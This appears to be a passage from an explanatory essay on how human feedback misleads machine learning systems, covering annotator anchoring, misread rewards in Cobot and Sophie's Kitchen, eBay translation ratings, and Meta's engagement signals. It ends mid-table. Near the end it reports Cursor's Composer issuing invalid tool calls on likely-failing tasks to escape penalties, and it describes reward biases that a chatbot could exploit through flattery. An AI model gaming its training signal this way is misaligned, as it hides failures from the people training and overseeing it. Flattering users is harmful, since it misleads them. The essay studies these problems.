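The human majority and GPT-4 overlapped on 40% of labels without suggestions and on 81% to 87% with them. Telling workers that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the rise. Full agreement among all five workers rose from 8% to 38% when the labels were already highlighted. Text suggestions also moved "basing decisions on data" from the rarest reason for getting vaccinated, with 4 occurrences, to a tie for second place among the personal motives, with 19.

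Schroeder and colleagues then used both sets of human labels to grade GPT-4. They calculated an F1 score, which penalises both missed and unnecessary labels and has a maximum of 1. GPT-4 scored 0.47 against the unassisted labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although its answers were the same in both cases. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from the open model Llama 3.1, that model's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

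The experiment does not show that the assisted labels were worse, because the task was subjective, unassisted workers often disagreed with one another, and the suggestions may have helped workers notice themes that people had overlooked. But the assisted labels cannot be an independent test of the model that suggested them. Higher agreement does not show that the labels were accurate either, because all five workers saw the same suggestions.

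GPT-4's suggestions did not save time. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with them, although the assisted groups also answered an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers reported more confidence in their work, but their failure rate on simple comprehension checks did not change significantly.

In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 participants reviewed suggested figures for greenhouse gas emissions taken from tables in company reports. The researchers had prepared the suggestions and knew which were wrong. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to correct it. Having to correct errors made people more likely to accept wrong suggestions. An interface that makes agreeing easier than disagreeing therefore skews errors towards agreement with the model.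 A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect.

Participants who were sceptical of AI in a survey a week earlier found more errors than those who favoured automation. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of this result. Beck and colleagues also cite earlier work in which errors in reviewed machine labels were more systematic than errors in labels people produced alone.

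### When suggestions help

AI suggestions save time in some tasks. *AnnoABSA* (2026) reports a small test of a tool for labelling opinions about particular aspects of a product or service. Labelling took an average of 24.2 seconds per example with suggestions and 34.8 without, a 30.5% reduction. The paper also cites time reductions of 36% for labelling X-ray images and 73% for identifying propaganda in tweets. These savings matter when people would otherwise label far fewer examples.

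Showing annotators a model's answers can also improve label quality. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which covers a multilingual project with more than 10,000 examples, describes several cases in which a language model found labels that people had missed. One example was a complaint in Italian that a dish did not look vegetarian, which indicates something about the speaker's diet. The annotators gave their own answer before the software revealed the model's. This order records their independent judgment and still lets them catch omissions, but it saves much less time because they must do the full task first.

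Whether a suggestion makes the final label more accurate depends partly on how many people see it. Suppose a rater's error and a suggestion's error are independent, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the rater moves 35% of the way towards the suggestion. One rater's typical error then falls from 1 to 0.74, because the two errors partly cancel. But if 100 raters see the same suggestion, their average has a typical error of 0.36, compared with 0.10 without it. Averaging cannot remove the suggestion's error because it shifts every rater's answer in the same direction. Under these assumptions, a shared suggestion makes the average more accurate with up to four raters and less accurate with five or more. A more accurate suggestion would raise that threshold.

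The calculation also assumes that the labels are the end product. If they are used to train the model that made the suggestions, even a small error in the average can be harmful, because it matches what the model already gets wrong.

### Raters who let a language model answer

Some paid raters consult a language model without being asked to. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West had workers on the crowdwork site Amazon Mechanical Turk summarise research abstracts. Using keystroke records and a classifier trained to recognise machine-written text, they estimated that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. A follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), put the estimate at about 30%. Asking workers not to use a model and making it harder to use one, for instance by disabling copy and paste,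 cut this by about half.

Both figures predate current AI agents and concern writing. Choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing, so raters have less to gain from outside help, but a click leaves no text for a classifier to examine. Raters' use of AI would matter even if the model they consulted came from a different company than the model in training. In the New York experiment, Schroeder and colleagues compared Llama's labels with GPT-4's and found an F1 score of 0.62, well above either model's score against unassisted people. A developer who pays for human judgments but receives another model's answers may therefore get the preferences that language models share.

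### The effect of being asked for corrections

Asking for feedback can also change people's opinion of the system as a whole. In *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020) showed 153 people three rounds of 30 images in which a program had supposedly marked every human face with a box. Everyone saw 18 errors in total. Depending on the group, the program's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70%, or stayed at 80%. In half of the conditions, the researchers asked participants to correct the boxes and told them that the program would learn from their corrections between rounds. In the others, participants only marked each result as right or wrong. The researchers had actually prepared all the boxes in advance, and the corrections had no effect.

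People who made corrections thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less, whether or not it had improved. The differences were modest, accounting for about 3.5% of the variation in perceived accuracy and 4.9% of the variation in trust. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that fixing an error makes it more memorable than noticing it does. The experiment cannot confirm this, because the groups also differed in what they believed would happen to their answers. Feedback was also compulsory, while many products make it optional. The paper cites earlier research in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it.

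The result means that, for a system that learns from overall ratings, asking for corrections could lower the score without any change in quality. Comparisons over time may be less vulnerable. Participants who made corrections and those who did not gave similar answers when asked how much the program had changed, and both groups could generally tell whether it had improved or declined.

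## Rewards and corrections the learner misreads

Even a consistent, attentive teacher who isn't influenced by the system's guesses can mislead it if the algorithm interprets feedback differently from how the teacher meant it. A dog owner's "good" can mean that the dog did the right thing, that it is improving, or that it should go ahead and pick up the stick in front of it. A reinforcement learning program, which learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible, usually treats all three messages as a number credited to its latest action.

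### Cobot

LambdaMOO is a text-based online world, founded in 1990, whose users talk and act by typing commands. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes a program that logged in like any other user. Cobot had already become popular by chatting and answering questions. From May to October 2000 it also acted unprompted every few minutes, choosing from nine options such as raising a topic, introducing two users, starting a word game called a roll call, or keeping quiet. Anyone could type a command to reward or punish it. The program also counted playful gestures such as "hug" and "spank" as feedback, but gave them less weight.

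Cobot credited all feedback to its most recent unprompted action, but it also replied to users who addressed it. Someone who hugged it for a witty reply could therefore unknowingly reward the sports topic it had raised minutes earlier. Isbell and colleagues describe such misplaced rewards as noise and do not report how many there were. These rewards would cancel out only if witty replies were equally common after every kind of action. A topic that started more conversation would receive more misplaced rewards.

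Over the five months, 254 users gave feedback 3,171 times, about once for every twenty unprompted actions. Of these, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, User M, gave it 594 times. Cobot kept a separate model of each user's preferences and combined the models of whoever was present, which limited User M's influence on everyone else. For most users it learned almost no preference. Its model of User M chose roll calls 99% of the time, and its model of User S, who also gave a lot of feedback, chose comments on the social scene 38% of the time, compared with 11% for each if the choice were random.

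The average reward nevertheless fell during the experiment. In most reinforcement learning research, that would mean the program was getting worse. Isbell and colleagues suggest instead that users grew tired of tricks they had once enjoyed, and that satisfied users stopped giving feedback because they saw no need to keep rewarding correct behaviour. Users M and S reacted less often as the experiment went on, even though Cobot had learned to do what they had rewarded.

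The log only partly supports the second explanation. The total amount of feedback also fell, so punishments did not simply replace rewards. But two people are a small sample, and a bored trainer leaves the same record as a satisfied one. Average reward was still a poor measure of Cobot's success, because it fell even while the program was closely matching User M's choices.

### Sophie's Kitchen

*Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal, 2006) describes a laboratory study that gave a clearer view of what teachers meant by their rewards. Eighteen people tried to teach a virtual robot called Sophie to bake a cake by mixing flour and eggs in a bowl, transferring the batter to a tray and putting the tray in the oven. Participants could not tell Sophie what to do. They could only drag the mouse up or down to send a reward between −1 and +1, and click on an object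 to show what the reward was about. They earned $5 to $10, depending on how much of the task Sophie could do alone at the end.

Sophie learned by a standard method called Q-learning. For each situation s and action a, the program keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow. After each action it applies the update

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α, here 0.3, controls the size of the change. The discount factor γ, here 0.75, makes later rewards count for less than immediate ones.

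Suppose Sophie has just put down the spoon and is facing the shelf. The teacher clicks on the empty bowl and sends +1, meaning "pick that up next". If all the estimates start at zero, the formula raises the value of putting down the spoon from 0 to 0.3 and leaves the value of picking up the bowl at 0. The click on the bowl has no effect because the researchers recorded which object people chose but did not pass that information to the learning algorithm.

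Many participants used rewards this way, although the instructions described them as feedback. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or the tray while it sat empty on the shelf, and Thomaz and colleagues say these rewards could only be guidance. Eight people gave fewer than half of their object-specific rewards to the last object Sophie had used. In interviews, some said they had tried to point out the next object but it "didn't seem to work". Many stopped attaching rewards to objects as training went on.

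On average, 69.8% of participants' rewards were positive. Sophie's progress cannot fully explain this, because most participants already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Several participants said they thought Sophie would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that people gave up on negative rewards because Sophie showed no immediate reaction to them.

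Participants gave more feedback as training went on, although the researchers had expected them to give less as they got used to the task. They averaged 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training, in many cases to about one per action. Several said they had realised their feedback was working. Cobot's most active trainers gave less feedback over time, but they had months to grow satisfied or bored, while Sophie's teachers were in a single paid session with an unfinished task. A change in the amount of feedback can therefore mean different things in different settings. The increase was also poorly timed for Q-learning, which benefits more from early rewards than late ones.

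Only one of the 18 participants failed to teach Sophie the task, so the misread rewards did not usually prevent learning. The experiment had no comparison group, so it could not measure how much they slowed learning. Amershi and colleagues report that Sophie learned significantly better after Thomaz and Breazeal changed the interface and algorithm to accept guidance as a separate kind of message, which gives some indication of the effect. Thomaz and Breazeal also found that people used rewards less for encouragement when they had a separate button for it.

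### When circling pays better than arriving

A bias towards positive rewards can slow learning, and it can also teach a learner to put off finishing its task. Suppose someone is training a simulated robot to walk to a goal five steps away. The person gives +1 for each step towards the goal but, not wanting to be harsh, only −0.5 for each step away. Walking straight to the goal earns +5 and ends the task. Taking two steps forward and two steps back earns a net +1 and returns the robot to where it began. Six of these laps earn +6, more than walking straight to the goal, and the robot can continue for as long as the person keeps scoring.

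The discount factor determines whether circling is the better strategy. If a reward t steps in the future is multiplied by γᵗ, the two strategies are worth

Walking to the goal: (1 − γ⁵) / (1 − γ)

Circling forever: (1 − 0.5γ²) / ((1 − γ)(1 + γ²))

Circling is worth more than the walk when γ³ + γ⁵ exceeds 1.5, which requires a discount factor γ above about 0.93. With the factor of 0.75 used for Sophie, the walk is worth 3.05 and circling 1.84. With a factor of 0.99, common for long tasks, the walk is worth 4.90 and circling 25.75. If the person gave −1 for each step away, the walk would be worth more at any discount factor between 0 and 1.

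The numbers are invented, but researchers have observed the effect. Knox and Stone had people train a simulated robot frog to reach water. According to Amershi and colleagues, these experiments confirmed people's bias towards giving positive rewards and showed that it leads many learners to avoid the goal. The problem affects learners that value long-term reward in tasks that end at the goal, because reaching it also ends the praise.

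Knox and Stone's TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) avoids the problem by treating feedback as a judgment of the action. It trains a model to predict the score the person would give each available action, and takes the action with the highest predicted score, without adding the scores of later actions. After two steps forward, the robot in the example can continue for a predicted +1 or turn back for −0.5, so it continues. A generous trainer who adds the same amount to every score does not change this choice, because the difference between the two options stays the same.

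TAMER does no planning of its own, so if the person gives a reward only when the robot reaches the goal, the model cannot learn which earlier steps were good. Amershi and colleagues report that Knox and Stone later built an algorithm that learns from long-term human reward. The resulting robots coped better with changes in their surroundings and with unfamiliar situations than robots that chose actions based only on the next score.

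### Praise that fades as behaviour improves

TAMER assumes that a person's score for an action depends only on the action and the goal. MacGlashan and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption and found that trainers' praise or criticism of a decision also depended on how the learner was behaving at the time. A parent may likewise praise a small child for tying a shoelace but say nothing when a teenager does it.

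Their method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of a quantity called the advantage function:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect if the learner takes action a in situation s and then behaves as it currently does. V(s) is the total to expect if it behaves as it currently does from situation s onward. The advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), is positive when an action is better than the learner's usual behaviour and negative when it is worse.

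Suppose a robot can fetch a ball, which its owner values at 10, or ignore it, which is worth 0.

| Chance that the robot fetches | Value of usual behaviour | Advantage of fetching | Advantage of ignoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 | +8 | −2 |
| 50% | 5 | +5 | −5 |
| 90% | 9 | +1 | −9 |
| 100% | 10 | 0 | −10 |

The owner wants the same thing throughout, but praise for fetching falls from +8 to zero as fetching becomes normal, and criticism for ignoring the ball grows by the same amount. This would explain why feedback from Cobot's Users M and S declined, though boredom could also explain it.

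A learner that averages past scores can draw the wrong conclusion when praise fades. Suppose the robot has always ignored the ball. One day it brings the ball halfway, which the owner values at 4 and scores +4. The next day it brings the ball all the way and gets +10. The robot makes a habit of this, and the owner doesn't respond to the next nineteen full deliveries. If the program records silence as a score of 0, the average for a full delivery falls to 0.5, while the single halfway delivery keeps its +4. The program then switches to halfway deliveries, which the owner likes less.

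COACH instead uses each reaction once, to adjust the behaviour that prompted it. It changes the learner's settings by

α × f × ∇log π(a|s)

where f is the feedback, α is the learning rate, π(a|s) is the current probability of the action, and the last term is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. Praise makes the action more likely and criticism makes it less likely. Silence gives f = 0 and changes nothing, so the robot keeps fetching after the praise stops. MacGlashan and colleagues proved that the method converges to a local optimum, meaning behaviour that no small change would improve, and used it to teach several behaviours to a physical robot despite noisy image data.

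COACH's proof assumes that feedback follows the advantage function. People who reward an empty bowl to point out the next step violate that assumption too, so COACH would credit the wrong action, as Sophie did. Other designers have a robot check whether a correction fits any goal it knows before learning from it.

### Different scores for the same failure

Teachers also disagree about how to score a failed attempt. In an experiment presented at the CogSci conference in 2025, 36 people gave a robot numerical scores during a card game. They scored the same failures differently because they had different ideas about partial credit. The researchers extended each person's scoring pattern to further cases and used the results to train a model in simulation. The model learned significantly better from some reasonable scoring strategies than from others.

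In an invented example, a robot picks the right card and drops it, then picks the wrong card and places it neatly. One teacher gives both attempts 0 because both failed. Another gives the first attempt 6 out of 10 and the second 2. The first teacher's scores are accurate but don't show which attempt came closer to success. The second teacher's scores do, but a program that treats any score above 5 as a success would learn to drop cards.

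Participants' familiarity with machine learning, AI or the task had no significant effect on how well their strategies trained the model. With 36 people, the study could have missed a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that choosing more knowledgeable teachers would solve the problem. Because the training took place in simulation, the study also doesn't show whether people would adjust their scoring after seeing what the robot learned from it.

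### Correcting one word in a classifier

A number can be interpreted in many ways, so it seems sensible to let people explain what the system got wrong. Some programs show users the features, or pieces of information, that the model uses to make a decision, and let users change them. In a program that sorts text, these are often individual words.

Suppose a classifier judges film reviews by adding up a weight for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. It has learned a weight of +1 for "great" and −1.5 for "miss". A user notices that it has marked "Great fun, don't miss it" as negative, with a total of −0.5. The user deletes "miss" from the model, which raises the total to +1, and the classifier now correctly marks the review as positive. But "Great cast, but give it a miss" also rises from −0.5 to +1, and the classifier now gets that review wrong. If 100 reviews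 contain both words and no other weighted words, and 70 of them advise against the film, the correction reduces the number of right answers from 70 to 30.

The user was right about the review on the screen, but meant only that "miss" is not a criticism after "don't". The program applied the correction to every review containing "miss", even though most of those reviews were negative and the old weight already reflected that.

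In *Local Decision Pitfalls in Interactive Machine Learning*, Wu, Weld and Heer (2019) studied this kind of editing with 25 people who had taken a machine learning course or built models. Each started with a classifier trained on 400 film reviews, using about 6,460 words and phrases. Participants saw the 56 most informative words one at a time and judged whether each was relevant. They also saw the classifier's F1 score with and without the word, measured on 100 other reviews. If they judged a word irrelevant, the program removed it and retrained the classifier.

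By the end, participants had seen the F1 score on the 100 reviews rise from an average of 0.767 to 0.807. On a separate set of 2,500 reviews whose scores they never saw, the average had fallen from 0.774 to 0.763.

The fall in score is less certain than the false improvement. Wu and colleagues found that the fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.23), but they also report a standard deviation of 0.019 for the change in score. If this is the variation between the 25 participants, the average fall of 0.011 is nearly three standard errors below zero, which would normally be significant, so the published figures are not quite consistent. The safest reading is that the edits did not help and may have done slight harm.

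Participants seem to have relied more on the words' meanings than on the displayed scores. They removed an average of 28.3 words, but the scores supported removing only about half of them. In a related experiment with 100 online workers, a word's emotional strength also predicted people's choices better than its score did. The classifier depends on how each word combines with thousands of others in reviews that nobody on the project has read, and neither a word's meaning nor its score provides that information.

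Wu and colleagues then ran 97,200 simulations in which a program made the edits, using rules based partly on the participants' choices. Overall, the edits had no reliable effect. They helped slightly when there were 500 examples for building and checking the classifier, made no clear difference with 1,000, and did harm with 5,000. Replacing single words with phrases, which would have solved the problem with "don't miss", did no better on average than deleting words. These results come from simple classifiers and simulated users, but the pattern is plausible because a person's general knowledge of language is most useful when a model has seen few examples. As the model sees more, that knowledge becomes more likely to override something correct.

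Ahn and colleagues (2007) had already reported a similar risk with YourNews, a personalised news service that let readers view and edit their interest profiles. Readers liked this control, but their edits could make the recommendations worse.

### The same corrections used in two ways

Whether a correction helps also depends on how the program uses it. Stumpf, Rajaram and colleagues (2009), in *Interacting Meaningfully with Machine Learning Systems*, showed 13 students printed emails that a program had sorted into folders, with explanations of its choices. The students, who had no background in computer science, wrote whatever they liked on the printouts, for example that the program should pay more attention to a certain word. The researchers fed the comments about words into two algorithms and tested both on 371 other emails.

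The first algorithm treated the comments as constraints. If a student gave a word less importance, the program deleted it. If a student gave a word more importance, the program had to treat it as evidence for the student's folder and rank it above the most informative words the student had not chosen. On average, the students' explanations made this classifier 3% to 5% less accurate than one that learned only which folder each email belonged in.

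The second algorithm, called user co-training, used the comments less directly. It built a simple second classifier from the words a student had chosen for each folder, and this classifier proposed folders for unsorted emails. The program added the most confident proposals to the main classifier's training examples. This made the main classifier more accurate for 11 of the 13 students. When students gave feedback on explanations that showed similar emails instead of keywords, accuracy rose for seven of 12 students, and the average gain was not statistically significant.

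Since both algorithms used comments from the same people, bad advice alone cannot explain the first result. Stumpf and colleagues found several causes. Some students pointed out words the program had already learned, such as "enron" for a folder of news about the company Enron. Others named too few words to make a difference. In some cases the constraints forced the classifier's settings away from values that fitted the emails better. Co-training let the main classifier weigh the advice against its other examples. The comparison covered only 13 people and two folders, and the researchers warn against concluding that co-training is always better.

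For their next experiment, described in *Integrating Rich User Feedback into Intelligent User Interfaces* (2008), Stumpf, Sullivan and colleagues built a version of co-training into an email program that responded to corrections immediately. Forty-three students spent up to 40 minutes moving emails between folders and adding, removing or strengthening keywords. The researchers had usable records for 30 of them and tested the resulting classifiers on 1,051 other emails.

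For 60% of the participants, the classifier that used their keywords and folder choices did better than a baseline trained on the original owners' folders. The gains ranged from under one percentage point to 54, and the largest loss was 46 points. Average accuracy across participants was about 30% with keywords, 29% for the baseline and 28% for a classifier trained only on the participants' own folder choices. The keywords therefore affected many individual classifiers a lot but barely changed the average.

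Participants could see this instability on their screens. The program highlighted every email whose predicted folder had changed, and some participants complained that altering one word turned most of the inbox red. One described the process as "1 step forward, 2 steps back". Keyword changes were only part of the cause. When the researchers trained one participant's classifier on correctly labelled emails, with no keyword changes, adding a single example made it misfile almost every email from one folder. All the participants' classifiers showed similar swings early in training, so a keyword correction at that stage could have a much larger effect than it merited.

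The participants were also sorting other people's emails, and they agreed with the original owners' folders only 64.2% of the time. Some of the counted errors may have been different but sensible ways of filing. People who spent longer between emails tended to get more accurate classifiers, which suggests that care helped, although the researchers did not assign their pace.

### What teachers expect the system to learn

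Users can also misunderstand the learner. Sophie's teachers at first thought clicking on an object would direct the learner's attention to it, and many of the email users expected the program to follow their instructions more closely than it did. Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues examined such expectations in *No Explainability without Accountability*, using two experiments with 180 participants each. People reviewed 20 emails that a model had labelled as about hockey or baseball. Some could correct the labels, some could name the important words, and others could give no feedback.

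Participants who gave detailed feedback expected the most improvement, but people generally expected the model to get better even when they could not teach it. The researchers never updated the model. A user who believes a system learns from its own mistakes has less reason to correct them, though the experiments did not test whether people act on that belief.

Smith-Renner and colleagues found that letting people give feedback to the less accurate of two models reduced frustration and increased trust. Honeycutt and colleagues had found that asking people to correct boxes around faces reduced trust. The tasks differed in several ways, so the results do not necessarily conflict, but neither supports a general rule about how giving corrections affects users' opinions. Smith-Renner and colleagues also found that asking participants for important words without explaining the model's decisions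 reduced trust in the more accurate model. These participants had to suggest words without seeing which ones the model already used.

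## Ratings and behaviour logs from commercial products

The researchers who studied Sophie's teachers could ask them what they had meant by a reward. A company with millions of users usually has only a log of stars, clicks and edits, and its engineers have to work out what each entry indicates about the product's output. eBay, Meta and the makers of Cursor have each described what happened when they trained models on such logs or considered doing so.

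### Star ratings of translated product titles

eBay uses machine translation to show English product titles to Spanish-speaking shoppers. When a shopper moved the mouse over a translated title, the page displayed the original title and five stars for rating the translation. Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues (2018), in *Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?*, analysed about 148,000 of these ratings, covering 69,412 titles. About a third of the titles had more than one rating, which the researchers averaged. Half of all titles had five stars.

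Three bilingual experts then rated 1,000 of the translations on the same scale. The rank correlation between their average ratings and the shoppers' was −0.05, which means there was almost no relationship between them. A correlation of 1 would mean that both groups ranked the translations in the same order.

The experts were not a reliable standard either. Their agreement with one another was 0.12 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This statistic treats ratings of 4 and 5 as just as serious a disagreement as ratings of 1 and 5, so the experts may have been closer than the figure suggests. But they could also miss faults. One title listed three varieties of bean: yellow Berggold, Purple King and green Top Crop. The translation left "Bean Bush" in English and merged two of the names into a purple and green "Top Crop King". Shoppers gave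 it an average of 1 star, a reasonable rating given these errors, while the experts gave it 4.66.

Three more experts were asked only whether they agreed with each of 2,000 user ratings. At least two of the three agreed with 42.3% of the ratings, mostly the high ones. The sample was balanced between high and low ratings, so the experts would probably have agreed with a larger share of the full log, where high ratings dominate. Their agreement with one another was higher, at 0.45, but seeing the users' ratings first may have influenced them all in the same direction.

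Kreutzer and colleagues suggest that, besides translation quality, a star rating might reflect the product's picture, the product itself, satisfaction with the purchase or deliberate sabotage. Shoppers had no instructions on what the stars meant, while the experts' written criteria put complete information ahead of fluent wording. The log contains only the number of stars, so nobody can separate these influences afterwards.

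### Training on the stars

The researchers started with a translation model that had not been trained on product titles. They measured its progress with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches the wording of a human one. The first training method made translations with above-average ratings more likely and those with below-average ratings less likely. The BLEU score fell from 28.38 to 28.19. When the researchers randomly shuffled the star ratings among the translations, the score was again 28.19, so the real ratings had been no more useful than random ones.

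The second method added a reward model that learned to predict how many stars a new translation would get. Its predictions had a correlation of only about 0.1 with the actual ratings. Training the translation system with this model raised its predicted rating, but its BLEU score barely changed, at 28.41, and its output needed more editing to match the human translations. Kreutzer and colleagues found that the reward model greatly overrated translations with major faults. This is the kind of over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues simulated, but here the reward model was trained on real users' ratings.

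A simulation helps rule out the training methods as the cause. The researchers replaced the stars with scores calculated by comparing each translation with a human one. The first method then raised BLEU by 1.8 points, and shuffling the scores removed the gain. The comparison is inexact because the simulated scores were for the starting model's own translations, while the stars were for those of eBay's live system. The simulated scores also closely resembled the final test, which gave them an advantage. Still, the method that learned nothing from the stars could learn from informative ratings.

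In another experiment, the researchers trained the model to imitate only the translations that shoppers had given five stars, which raised the BLEU score to 34.35. A random selection of the same size gave 34.16, and using every translation regardless of its rating gave 34.47, but these differences were not statistically significant. The model had improved because it was trained on examples of product titles for the first time, and eBay could have supplied those without collecting any ratings. Without the random selection, the researchers could easily have credited the ratings with a gain of six points.

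### What shoppers typed into the search box

eBay also had implicit feedback. When someone searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, found matching products, and translated their titles into Spanish. If the shopper clicked on a title, the site stored the query with it. Kreutzer and colleagues removed cases where translating the query had changed nothing or where the product's title contained almost none of the translated query's words. This left 164,065 examples, 15% of the original collection.

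A search query, unlike a star rating, contains the shopper's own name for the product. One shopper searched for "candado bicicleta", a bicycle lock. The site found a suitable product but translated "lock" in its title as "cerradura", a word more often used for a lock built into a door. The title contained one of the shopper's two words, so it scored 0.5. A version with "candado" would have scored 1.

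As with the star ratings, imitating only the highest-scoring translations gave no clear advantage over imitating a random selection of the same size (BLEU 34.17 against 34.13). Results improved when the researchers rewarded individual words that matched the query. BLEU was slightly higher than for a model that had imitated all the stored translations (34.52 against 34.39), and the average share of query words in the translated titles rose from 63.2% to 68.1%, compared with 46.0% for the starting model.

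Most of the total gain in BLEU therefore came from the examples here too, and the training had targeted the share of query words. The model did learn some useful vocabulary from the signal, such as the usual Spanish word for a power drill. But the signal was also biased, because a model trained only on matching words would have learned to produce titles containing only the query. The researchers therefore combined this reward with ordinary imitation. Even then, the model inserted "para" ("for") into a title after seeing it in queries for shoe boxes, and left out the word for "women".

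### Predicting a thumbs-up or another message

Meta lets users create AI characters and chat with them on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company developed 15 versions of the model behind these characters to increase engagement, both the number of people using the characters and how much they used them. The main reward model learned from paid annotators' choices between replies, but the team also trained smaller models to predict how real users would react.

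One of them predicted whether the user would send another message within ten minutes. Another predicted whether the user would give the latest reply a thumbs-up. The models received the character's description, the conversation so far and the reply, and produced a probability p. The training penalty was

−log p if the user reacted, and −log(1 − p) if the user did not

A prediction of 0.1 therefore receives a penalty of 2.30 if the user gives a thumbs-up and 0.11 if not. Over many examples, the average penalty is lowest when the predictions match the observed frequencies. If 3% of a certain kind of reply get a thumbs-up, the best prediction is 0.03. The model can use anything that helps it predict the click, including the topic, the point in the conversation and the user's mood, even if it is unrelated to the quality of the reply.

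The predicted event, another message within ten minutes, can also be ambiguous. Users send one when they have to repeat a request the chatbot ignored, and they may leave without sending one when they got exactly what they wanted.

Nie and colleagues judged the predictions for both reactions unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning, because they found four biases that a chatbot could exploit. In a small study, the predictions had correlated strongly with the main reward model's scores and risen from version 7 to version 12, which would usually be a good reason to trust them.

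### Four biases in Meta's signals

The first is delayed feedback. Suppose a user asks for a birthday poem and the chatbot asks who it is for. The user answers, receives a personal poem and gives it a thumbs-up. In the training data, the poem counts as a success and the question as a reply with no thumbs-up, even though the question improved the poem. Nie and colleagues found that the thumbs-up model favoured long answers over clarifying questions. A chatbot trained on that model's predictions could raise its score by writing a long, generic poem without asking anything.

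People also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the chatbot is likely to be thanking them or wishing them good night. The model that predicts the reaction therefore scores responses higher when they contain these phrases. A chatbot could raise its score by telling the user, halfway through a recipe, that it was lovely to talk. Nie and colleagues compare the result to the sycophancy OpenAI found in ChatGPT, a tendency to flatter or agree with users at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

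The ratio of praise to complaint also varied greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. Nie and colleagues do not give the figures, but suppose 90% of reactions to romantic replies and 60% of reactions to images are positive. A model that recognises only the type of conversation can predict those rates and be right on average, even if it cannot tell a good picture from a bad one. When a user asks for a picture of a bridge, the chatbot could then raise its score by adding a flirtatious remark that makes the conversation look romantic.

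Meta had a related problem with its main reward model. The team wanted to train on difficult prompts and first chose those whose replies had the lowest average scores. But longer conversations generally scored lower, so this method selected role-play and romantic prompts four times too often. The team then generated several replies to each prompt and chose the prompts where the scores varied most. Comparing replies to the same prompt removes score differences between types of conversation.

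The fourth bias comes from earlier turns. If a user has just written "haha, you're the best", they are likely to give the next reply a thumbs-up almost regardless of its content. Nie and colleagues found that the models relied too heavily on such signs of satisfaction and too little on the reply they were supposed to judge. A chatbot that learned from whole conversations could exploit this by keeping the user cheerful, for example by agreeing with a false claim, so that its later replies scored well. Meta's training optimised one reply at a time with the earlier conversation fixed, which limits this shortcut, but the scores would still be a poor guide to which reply was best.

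A chatbot can pick up habits from sources other than its reward. To reduce emoji use, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from the chatbot's replies before the reward model scored the text, so emojis could no longer raise the score. The average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier messages. An engineer who saw only the rise might have wrongly concluded that it came from raters liking emojis.

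The evidence for the four biases is weaker than the eBay evidence. Nie and colleagues report the biases as observations, without saying how large they were, and describe no test in which a chatbot trained directly on predicted thumbs-ups got worse. The failure of version 12, which they had trained too hard against the main reward model, also made them more cautious.

They kept the predicted reactions only as additional scores for choosing training examples. For each prompt, a model generates several replies, and the software ranks them and adds the best one to the next training set if its score is high enough. A biased score can still lead the software to pick the wrong reply, but only from the handful the model has already generated. Reinforcement learning repeatedly adjusts the chatbot towards whatever scores highest, so it has many more chances to find replies that exploit a bias.

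### Failures that Cursor discarded

Composer is Cursor's model for larger programming tasks. It reads files, runs commands and edits code. In a report of 26 March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain that they train it on real users' responses as well as on simulated tasks because a simulation can copy a programmer's computer quite accurately, but the programmer is much harder to simulate.

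Each training cycle takes about five hours. The software collects billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from people's work with the current version and converts users' responses into rewards. The engineers use these rewards to update the model, then test the new version for serious losses of ability. If it passes, they release it and begin again. Because the cycle is short, nearly all the responses concern the version being trained. The signal is still noisy, so each update needs a lot of data.

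Composer reads files and runs commands by issuing instructions in a particular format, called tool calls. The training software originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. This is a common way to clean data, since a malformed instruction may look like a technical fault unrelated to the quality of the code. But Jackson and colleagues found that Composer had learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Because the software discarded those examples, Composer received no penalty for failing.

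Composer's actual rewards are different and unpublished, but the simplified rewards for Cursor's Tab model (0.75 for acceptance, −0.25 for rejection) show how this works. An attempt with a chance p of acceptance earns p − 0.25 on average, so an honest attempt at a task with a 10% chance of success earns −0.15. A broken call adds nothing to the training data, which here has the same effect as a reward of 0. The model therefore does better by breaking the call whenever its chance of success is below 25%.

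Discarded examples can't directly reinforce the broken calls. But the penalties make honest attempts at hard tasks less likely. Since the probabilities of all the options must add up to one, the other options become more likely, including broken calls, which are among the few that are never penalized.

Now suppose users set 50 easy tasks with a 90% chance of success and 50 hard ones with a 10% chance.

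| Behaviour and scoring | Tasks completed | Examples kept | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts every task | 50 | 100 | 0.25 |
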